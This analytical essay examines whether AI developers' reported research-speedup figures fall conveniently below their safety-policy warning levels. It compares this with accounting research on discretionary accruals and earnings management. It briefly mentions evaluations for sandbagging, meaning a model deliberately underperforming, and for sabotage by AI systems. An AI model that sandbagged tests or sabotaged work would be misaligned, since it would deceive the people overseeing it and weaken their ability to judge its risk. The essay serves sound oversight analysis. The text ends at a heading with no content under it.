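# Measurement choices and the understatement of AI research speedups

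## The speedup figures that developers report and the levels that trigger action

AI research acceleration is how much faster AI development goes because AI systems do part of the work. The companies that build the most capable models now use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and some publish estimates of how much this helps. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That figure doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives, because people still choose the problem, check the output and wait for training runs to finish. The speedup itself is much harder to measure.

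Researchers worry about AI research speedups because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help even more. The far end of this process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system would produce the next, better one with hardly any human work. The main concern in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, is that automated AI research could make every other danger on the company's list, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. Anthropic does not claim to have reached this point. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a model that can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still lags far behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

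Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they cannot see how long the company's projects took before and after the model arrived, how many staff and chips the company added in the meantime, or how its engineers use the model day to day. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to release an internal system it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its best public model. Even where measurements exist, the company keeps most of them private, for what it calls competitive reasons. So the only party able to measure the acceleration is usually the company that has promised to act on the result.

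### The warning levels

A warning level is the degree of capability or acceleration at which a developer has said it will act, for example by strengthening safeguards. Whether a speedup figure falls below that level depends on the exact wording in a particular edition of the developer's policy.

Anthropic's current wording for its automated-research level dates from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026. The company will treat the level as met if it determines either that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or that there has been a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress for reasons probably related to automation.

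Acceleration counts as dramatic only if several conditions hold together:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The doubling holds against both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions, where "extended" means at least three model generations.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
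- If the trend continues, still greater acceleration looks likely.

Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies "effective" scale by 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, which multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. In general, doubling the rate squares the yearly multiplier rather than doubling it. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

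Anthropic has reworded this level repeatedly. It first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. In a full rewrite in February 2026, it described the level as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic settled on faster progress. The July revision addressed the case where growth in computing power slows so much that progress would fall to half its old pace, but AI help restores it. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to a world without it, but the trend would look unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the level, because the level is meant to catch the onset of runaway improvement and a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect one. In the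 same note, it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The April change came five days before a major determination, and the July change came sixteen days before one. The timing is awkward, and the July change narrows the circumstances in which the level counts as crossed. But Anthropic published its reasons with both changes, the reason it gave in July is sensible in itself, and motive can't be inferred from the dates alone.

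The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level applies if OpenAI has an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, or if a model brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks.

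The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. The acceleration level applies once people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically, but Google DeepMind attaches no number to "substantially". The automation level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

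These levels differ between developers. A sustained threefold acceleration clearly caused by automation would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold for Critical. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on how people there interpreted the adverb in it.

### What a developer has promised to do

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that pledge with a looser policy, which separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

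A model that crosses the level counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which triggers two obligations. If the company's public risk report on such a model omits information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly unredacted version, and the reviewer may publish its criticism. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A related clause requires Anthropic to match its competitors' safety measures, with delays if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all of them have good ones. The company also lists plans, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its own AI development, many of which it would pursue anyway.

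OpenAI's 2025 text calls for a defined standard of security controls at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that level's standard.

A figure slightly below a threshold can be very valuable to a company, though how valuable depends on the company and the circumstances. At OpenAI, it could determine whether the company continues training a model or stops. At Anthropic, the largest consequence is a delay, which applies only under certain conditions about competitors, and Anthropic would judge whether those conditions are met. The stakes outside the companies may be higher than the policies alone suggest, since GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

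### How a determination is made

A determination is the developer's formal finding that a model does or does not cross a level. Anthropic publishes the most detail about the steps leading to one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, shows them well. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safety findings, published at release.

Anthropic tests its models' AI research skills on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. It designed these as "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills needed to speed up research meaningfully. In one task, the model makes a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of human effort, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with forty hours. Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speedup.

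A model's score also depends on its scaffold and on elicitation. The scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies tools, memory and a way to work in steps. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. In a cybersecurity test in the same document, Opus 5's average score rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped early without fully succeeding. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best attempt, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

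Testers also decide which version of the model to examine. In its biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran several versions from different stages of training and reported the highest score to estimate the model's maximum capability. It ran the AI-research tests on one earlier version that it considered representative.

These tests are now saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them or rule anything out. Opus 5 beat the human thresholds on all but two tasks. It passed 80.9% of the complex tests in a compiler-writing task, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with forty hours of work, and it missed the threshold in a forecasting task that two earlier Claude models had met. Anthropic still reports the results for comparison but says that its finding does not rest on them.

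Anthropic also tracks capability with its own variant of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so the company can plot models over time and look for changes in the rate of improvement. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) on 40 benchmarks, and Claude Mythos 5, the company's previous frontier model, scored 161.3 on 67. The difference is well within the error. To measure a change, Anthropic computes a slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate, using only frontier models. It left Opus 5 out as a non-frontier model, even though its score was nominally the highest the company had measured.

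Anthropic also uses internal measures, which combine productivity estimates with indicators of how much of its research output involves AI help. In July, it interpreted these as showing that AI gives a meaningful boost, concentrated in engineering execution, but falls short of a sustained doubling of the overall pace that could be credited to AI. Readers have to take most of this on trust. A partial check is that the company saw no jump in internal use when Opus 5 arrived, since such a jump would be hard to miss.

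The rest of the determination depends on judgement. On the substitution route, the company said the most significant factor was its own daily use of Opus 5. Staff had worked with the model extensively, and the company said it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. There is no score for how close a model is to replacing staff. Earlier determinations relied on staff surveys for the same purpose.

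Anthropic publishes the result in a system card with each release and in a Risk Report, which it promises every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all of the company's relevant models together and argues for an overall level of risk. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, give final approval. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body whose explicit approval the policy requires only in certain cases. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees an edited version. The chief executive has a conflict of interest common in companies, because the opposite finding might oblige the company to slow down.

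### Determinations in 2026

In all its findings over the year, Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the level that would trigger action, but with less and less confidence. In February it found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the level then in force, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its models anyway, which it would have had to do in some form if the level had been crossed.

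METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the automated-research section of the company's February Risk Report with access to unpublished material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because most of the relevant tests had saturated and the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This verdict is more useful than plain agreement or disagreement because it separates whether the company was right from whether it had shown it.

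Claude Mythos Preview, in April, was the harder case because its gains were above the previous trend. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and so concluded that the level had not been crossed, though "with less confidence than for any prior model". For Opus 5 in July, it reported no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive".

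The Risk Report of August 2026 covers models up to July 15, including the unreleased Model 2. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI has made its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic again found that the level had not been met, but it lowered its confidence because of the saturated tests. The July policy does not make quite the same comparison with a world without AI help, and this difference matters later in the report.

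In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the capability index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how far a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only the index would think little had changed. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's abilities, perhaps because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not focus on general skills. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

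Mowshowitz is resigned about the thresholds. He expects that if a leading developer's model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects that a developer would act on a plainly dangerous model even if it technically fell short. If he is right, the exact figure matters less than the company's judgment, which would reassure only people who already trust the company.

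The people who produce these figures have room for choice at almost every step, and four kinds of choice matter most:

1. How hard to push a model in testing.
2. Which tasks and benchmarks to count, and when to retire one.
3. What "speedup" means: faster staff, faster progress than before, or faster progress than there would have been without AI.
4. How much of a faster pace to credit to AI, and how much to staff, computing power or tools.

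None of these choices requires anyone to state a falsehood, and having room to choose doesn't show that anyone used it to get a lower number. Including Opus 5 in the slope ratio would probably have made the recent trend look slightly flatter and the acceleration smaller, because Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 and scored about the same. So leaving it out probably didn't lower the ratio, even though it excluded a high score.

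## Discretionary accruals: how permitted estimates move reported profit

A company's reported profit depends partly on forecasts, which gives its managers similar room for judgment. Accounting researchers have tried since the 1980s to find out how managers use that room.

A company's profit for the year differs from the cash it took in. If a customer receives goods in December and pays in February, the sale counts in December. If a machine will last ten years, accountants spread its cost over those ten years. If some of the goods will break under warranty, the company subtracts the expected repair bill in the year of the sale. Accountants call these adjustments accruals, and profit equals cash flow plus accruals. Some accruals leave little to decide, such as an unpaid invoice from a reliable customer, but others require a manager to choose an estimate.

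A company sells goods for 1,000 and pays 900 in cash costs, so it ends the year with 100 more in cash. The goods carry a warranty. Past repair costs have varied and the product has changed a little, so any estimate of warranty costs between 2% and 5% of sales is defensible. At 2%, the company sets aside 20 and reports a profit of 80. At 5%, it sets aside 50 and reports a profit of 50. The goods and the cash are the same and neither report is false, but the first profit is 60% higher than the second.

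Suppose the repairs are done the next year and cost 35. If the company set aside 20, it must take another 15 out of the second year's profit, and if it set aside 50, it can add 15 back. Total profit over the two years is the same either way, so the choice of estimate only moves profit from one year to the other.

Whether the 2% is improper depends on why the manager picked it. Paul Healy and James Wahlen defined earnings management in 1999 as managers using their judgement in financial reporting, or in structuring transactions, to alter the accounts, either to mislead some stakeholders about the company's performance or to influence the outcome of contracts that depend on the reported numbers. One manager might choose 2% because the new product has rarely broken. Another might choose it because the bank can call in its loan if profit falls below 60. Only the second is managing earnings, although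 the two sets of accounts look identical. A managed figure, in accounts or elsewhere, is one that someone produced through permitted choices to get a result they wanted.

Discretion can also make accounts more accurate, because managers can use their estimates to reveal things about their business that investors don't know. *Earnings management*, a textbook chapter on accounting research, includes this view.

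Earnings management becomes fraud when the company breaks the accounting rules to deceive. The chapter's example is the contact lens division of Bausch & Lomb, which shipped large quantities of lenses to distributors in the last two weeks of its 1993 financial year. Some employees gave distributors unauthorised rights to return the lenses, so these were not real sales. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company improperly booked $42.1 million of revenue and overstated its net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11%. If the distributors had truly bought the extra lenses, the company might have broken no accounting rule. Researchers call this kind of selling real earnings management, because it changes the business as well as the books.

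### Separating normal accruals from discretionary ones

Outsiders can't read a manager's mind, but they can compute a company's total accruals from its published accounts. They take the change in current assets other than cash, subtract the change in current liabilities other than short-term debt, and then subtract depreciation. The hard part is deciding how large the accruals would have been if nobody had managed them. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, estimated this with a regression:

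$$\frac{TA_{it}}{A_{i,t-1}} = \alpha_1\frac{1}{A_{i,t-1}} + \alpha_2\frac{\Delta REV_{it}}{A_{i,t-1}} + \alpha_3\frac{PPE_{it}}{A_{i,t-1}} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $i$ is the company and $t$ is the year.
- $TA_{it}$ is the company's total accruals in that year.
- $A_{i,t-1}$ is its total assets at the end of the year before. Dividing by assets puts large and small companies on one scale.
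- $\Delta REV_{it}$ is the change in revenue since the year before. A growing company has more unpaid invoices and more stock, so its accruals rise for innocent reasons.
- $PPE_{it}$ is property, plant and equipment at their original cost. A company with many machines has a lot of depreciation, which is a negative accrual.
- $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are weights, which the researcher estimates separately for each company from its other years.
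- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the residual, the part of total accruals that the other terms do not account for.

The researcher uses the weights to predict the company's normal accruals in the year under suspicion. Discretionary accruals are the actual accruals minus this prediction, the part of reported profit that researchers attribute to managers' estimates rather than to cash flows or normal business conditions. Jones used the model to show that US companies seeking protection from imports made accruals that lowered their reported profits during the government's investigations, when looking weak could help their case.

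Suppose the warranty company has assets of 1,000 and no other accruals. Its total accruals are −0.02 of assets if it chooses the 2% estimate and −0.05 if it chooses 5%. If the regression predicts −0.03, the company's discretionary accruals are +0.01 in the first case and −0.02 in the second.

The residual contains everything the regression leaves out, so not all of it reflects managers' discretion. A faulty batch of goods that will need more repairs would also produce a residual of −0.02. A more systematic problem is that the residuals remain correlated with companies' earnings and cash flows (Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2026). A company can therefore appear to have managed its earnings because it had an unusual year.

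The manager can also influence the prediction itself. Booking sales too early raises revenue, so the regression predicts higher normal accruals and counts part of the manipulation as normal. In 1995, Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney tested a modified version of the model that subtracts the increase in unpaid invoices from the increase in revenue. This version treats any rise in credit sales in the suspect year as suspicious, so it would wrongly flag a company whose customers had started paying later.

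### How well the tests work

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested such methods by adding a known amount of manipulation to the accounts of 1,000 randomly chosen company-years and counting how often each of five methods detected it. *Earnings management* repeats this test on American company data from 1950 to 1991. The chance of detecting manipulation smaller than 10% of assets was generally well under 50%.

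For the warranty company, manipulation of 10% of assets would be 100, equal to all the cash the business generated in the year. The full range of defensible warranty estimates covers only 3% of assets. Bausch & Lomb had assets of about $2.46 billion in 1994, so the improper revenue was about 1.7% of its assets and the overstated income about 0.7%. A test on Bausch & Lomb's accounts alone would probably have missed a case that the regulator later proved.

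The same rerun measured false alarms in accounts that nobody had altered, using a test designed to raise them 5% of the time. With the Jones model, the test wrongly found profit-lowering accruals in 9.4% of companies and profit-raising ones in 7.8%. One possible reason is that predictions for a new year are less certain than the fit to the years used for estimation, and a simple test doesn't account for this. Cruder methods, such as comparing a company's accruals with its own past average, stayed close to 5%. But Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that all five methods raised too many false alarms among companies with extreme financial results.

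These tests examine one company at a time. Across many companies the noise partly averages out, so a small common shift can become visible even when no single company stands out. Godsell, Welker and Zhang, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, studied European companies that had asked for protection from cheap imports and so wanted to look weak to the regulator, a setting much like Jones's. They concluded that current methods can detect managed accruals where researchers can clearly identify the incentive. Companies that were raising equity or debt lowered their profits less, because they also had to look healthy to investors.

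### The missing small losses

A different approach ignores accruals and looks at the distribution of reported profits. If the warranty company's cash costs were 970, it would report a profit of 10 with the 2% estimate and a loss of 20 with the 5% estimate. Managers in that position have a strong reason to choose 2%. If many do, a chart of all companies' profits will show too few just below zero and too many just above it.

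Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that small losses were unusually rare and small profits unusually common. Likewise, small decreases in profit from the previous year were unusually rare and small increases unusually common. The usual explanation is that the benefit of avoiding a loss is roughly fixed, while the drawbacks of adjusting the accounts grow with the size of the adjustment, so adjusting is worthwhile only when the company would otherwise fall slightly short. The pattern does not show which of the companies with small profits adjusted their accounts.

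Durtschi and Easton (2005) argued in *Earnings Management?* that the gap doesn't prove earnings management, because researchers' own choices could produce it. Many studies divide profits by the share price to make companies comparable, but investors price loss-making companies differently. In an invented example, a profit of 1 cent on a $10 share is 0.1% of the price, while a loss of 1 cent on a $2 share is 0.5%. Dividing by price moves the small loss further from zero and can leave a gap that no manager caused. Some studies also include only companies that financial analysts follow, which can leave out loss-making companies more often than profitable ones.

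Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that other research choices make the gap disappear, not that the original choices created it. They sorted companies into four groups by market value, with medians ranging from $7.5 million in the smallest group to nearly $2 billion in the largest. A large company can shift its profit by far more dollars than a small one, so a chart with bars of the same dollar width for every company can hide the gap. They used wider bars for larger companies, without dividing profits by anything, and found a statistically significant gap in the three larger groups. The evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive.

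They also cite a study by Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the gap disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that tightened company reporting. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) describes earlier findings on annual profits in the same way. Researchers' methods had not changed in a way that could explain the disappearance. Because the gap closed when the incentive weakened, managers probably caused at least a large part of it.

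The argument is not fully settled. Degiannakis et al. (2023) list taxes and the way profits move over time as other proposed causes. They also cite research on companies trying to stay within the debt limits in their loan agreements, where the size of the gap depended on the width of the histogram bars. Debt limits are closer to AI warning levels than zero profit is, because a loan agreement states in advance what happens when a company crosses the limit.

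### Where the comparison with speedup figures holds and fails

Nobody can observe AI research acceleration directly, so a developer's staff have to estimate it, much as managers estimate next year's repairs. Several estimates may be defensible, and whether the developer has to act can depend on which one it reports. The second purpose in Healy and Wahlen's definition fits this situation well, although a safety policy is usually a promise and not a contract. The parts correspond roughly like this:

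| Company accounts | Speedup figures |
|---|---|
| Reported profit | Reported AI research acceleration |
| Zero profit, or a limit in a loan agreement | A warning level |
| The warranty rate | The share of faster progress credited to AI |
| The year in which a sale counts | The model version tested, and the date a test is retired |
| Normal accruals predicted from other years | The earlier rate of progress in a slope ratio |

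The last row matters most for method. Jones estimated a company's normal accruals from its other years and attributed the remainder to managers. Anthropic's slope ratio also starts from an earlier period, and Anthropic then has to judge how much of any change AI caused. In both cases, the remainder includes every cause that the calculation leaves out. However, a large remainder in accounting casts suspicion on the manager, while a large slope ratio counts towards crossing the developer's own threshold.

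Jones's companies are the closest precedent, because they gained from reporting a low number. The European companies that needed investors suggest a limit on how far a developer would understate its speedup. A developer that tells regulators its AI research acceleration is modest may also be telling investors that its models make its engineers far more productive. Both claims can be true, but too low a number could weaken its case to investors.

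The comparison fails in three important ways. The first is that accruals reverse. When the repair bills arrive, a manager who set aside too little has to report the shortfall. A speedup estimate never gets this kind of correction, because nobody will observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. Test scores are a partial exception. If a developer tests one model weakly and its successor thoroughly, the successor's improvement will look larger than it was, which offsets the earlier understatement. This correction doesn't happen if the developer tests every model equally weakly.

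Companies also have to follow common accounting rules. These don't set the warranty rate, but they require companies to estimate it, and an outside auditor checks whether the estimate is reasonable. Each AI developer writes its own definition of the threshold and can rewrite it, as Anthropic has. Outside checks, such as METR's review of one section of a report, are far more limited than an audit.

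Accounting researchers can compare thousands of companies, but only a handful of AI developers publish warning levels, so a chart of their speedup figures would have too few points to show a gap just below a threshold. Any one developer's history is also too short. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney required at least ten years of data for each company before testing a further year, and Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research only since October 2024. The leading AI developers are also unusual companies in unusual years, and accounting tests produce the most false alarms in such cases.

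One accounting technique could still work with only a few developers. Burgstahler and Chuk mention studies that found a gap in profit measures that managers had a reason to manage, but not in closely related measures that they had little or no reason to manage. If a developer published two measures of the same speedup and only one could trigger an obligation, a persistent difference between them would need explaining. Anthropic's published figures can't be compared this way yet, because the share of its code that Claude writes and the pace of progress are different quantities.

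## Three views of what measurement choices do to the reported figures

There are few AI developers to compare, so people who study the speedup figures have to rely on the wording of the policies, a few disclosures and the companies' incentives. Critics think the measurement choices give developers wide room to report figures below a warning level. The developers answer that judgement is unavoidable and that they use it reasonably. Sceptics think the figures may be too high, or that the measurements are too imprecise to show the direction of the error.

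Two events in November 2026 gave all three views new material. On November 5, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, estimating that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On November 10, after a year of negative findings, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its level for dramatic acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that this model has not met the level, though Anthropic calls that assessment uncertain.

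### Room to report below the warning level

Critics first object that OpenAI leaves key terms undefined. Its fivefold Critical level depends on "generational" improvements sustained for "several months", but OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two releases are equally large steps, or give a number of months. It also does not name a test for the other way to reach the level, a superhuman research scientist.

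A hypothetical example shows how much the missing definitions could matter. Suppose a generational improvement took 52 weeks in 2024 and a new model arrives ten weeks after the last one. Staff could sincerely count the new model as a full generation or as only four-fifths of one. If it is a full generation, the pace is 5.2 times the old one, which is above the line. If it is four-fifths of one, a full generation would take 12.5 weeks and the pace is about 4.2 times the old one, which is below the line.

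Critics add that the level would apply too late even if OpenAI read it strictly. If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace would produce two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition was met. OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. The conditions for doing so include acknowledging it publicly and promising to stay more protective than the competitor.

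This vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The policies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

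The second ground for criticism is that developers certify themselves. The same company defines the level, chooses the tests, weighs the results and announces the finding. Critics note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside testers for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), but none for self-improvement. They want an independent body to make the finding, because a developer's income depends on continuing development.

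Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They gave three reasons for the gaps:

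- Companies often have little incentive to spend resources on collecting the information.
- What they do collect may be sensitive, for example because it would show competitors how they work.
- Companies may release information selectively, to support a story that attracts investment.

Transparency rules in the European Union and California did little to fill these gaps, because they did not focus on indicators of research automation. Workshop participants worried that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were in use. But Toner and colleagues do not accuse developers of understating their speedups, and a company trying to attract investment would be more likely to exaggerate them.

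Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the closest thing to a worked example. According to Zinner, the public version said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which also saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public text understated the acceleration. If both figures refer to the same quantity, the public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

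METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on July 15 was low, but called it "plausible" that they had crossed the level by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the level, four days before the company's filing. She had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted results.

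### The developers' case

The developers argue that judgement is unavoidable, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Anthropic warned early in 2026, after a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future", a remark METR quoted in its review of the February Risk Report. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise discretionary language, concede that it may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

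They also argue that a warning level should isolate the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If a company triples its computing power and has an unusually good year, its models improve faster, but the gain doesn't feed on itself. A level that counted every fast year would impose safeguards designed for runaway improvement when none was occurring. The level is therefore meant to detect how much of a faster pace comes from automation, which is the question Anthropic asks. In April, Anthropic described the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview as "confidently attributable to human research", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It did not share the details, so readers could not check the most important step in the argument.

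Developers defend such secrecy on competitive grounds, and Anthropic adds a safety argument. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's November findings in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument is plausible but convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the redacted material.

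Companies may still share information that they don't make public. Some participants in CSET's workshop who had worked in government spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share.

The strongest part of the developers' defence is that Anthropic publishes evidence against itself. It disclosed that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and it gave METR access to its staff and internal data. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and admitted in a November amendment that this had already happened. It then announced that it had met the level set in its own policy. The policy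 allows that finding to be based on expected progress alone, and Anthropic used this discretion to reach the less convenient conclusion.

This is evidence against the idea that the company always chooses the lower figure, but candour in a prospectus is partly self-protection, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose serious risks. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing also does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would behave.

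### Figures that are too high, or too loose to sign

Much of the public evidence on speedups starts with staff estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be inaccurate. METR doubts that employees can answer such questions accurately, partly because of its own trials of AI's effect on programmers. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. In recent informal polls and interviews by METR, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic says the eightfold increase in its measure of code merged per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

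Companies can also gain from a high figure, because it impresses investors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, so it has incentives to report both high and low figures. Neither the low finding in August nor the high one in November is enough to show which incentive is stronger.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, co-wrote the CSET report and wants developers to publish much more about their speedups. But in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he argued that the company's published fourfold productivity uplift for Claude Mythos Preview was too high, if it meant that AI help was worth as much as having all staff work four times as fast. He guessed that the uplift in that sense was about 1.55.

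Greenblatt thought Anthropic erred in the other direction when it converted productivity into progress. The company said that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt calculated that about five would be enough. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one could make the estimate less accurate. Greenblatt's own forecasts may also have been too low. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

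Others think the trends are too poorly measured to support any claim about bias. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that, on Anthropic's capability index, models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That central estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of doing the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

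METR offers two explanations for that last gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. These explanations have different implications for the true speedup, and the index alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

Older measurements are no more precise. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). Better data may not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one group attributed it to limited intelligence and the other to poor software around the model.

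METR doesn't fully hold any of these views. In its review of the February report, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found the evidence inadequate. In November, it thought the company's public account understated the acceleration, but stressed that its own estimate was uncertain.

### Points in dispute

The disagreements come down to four questions.

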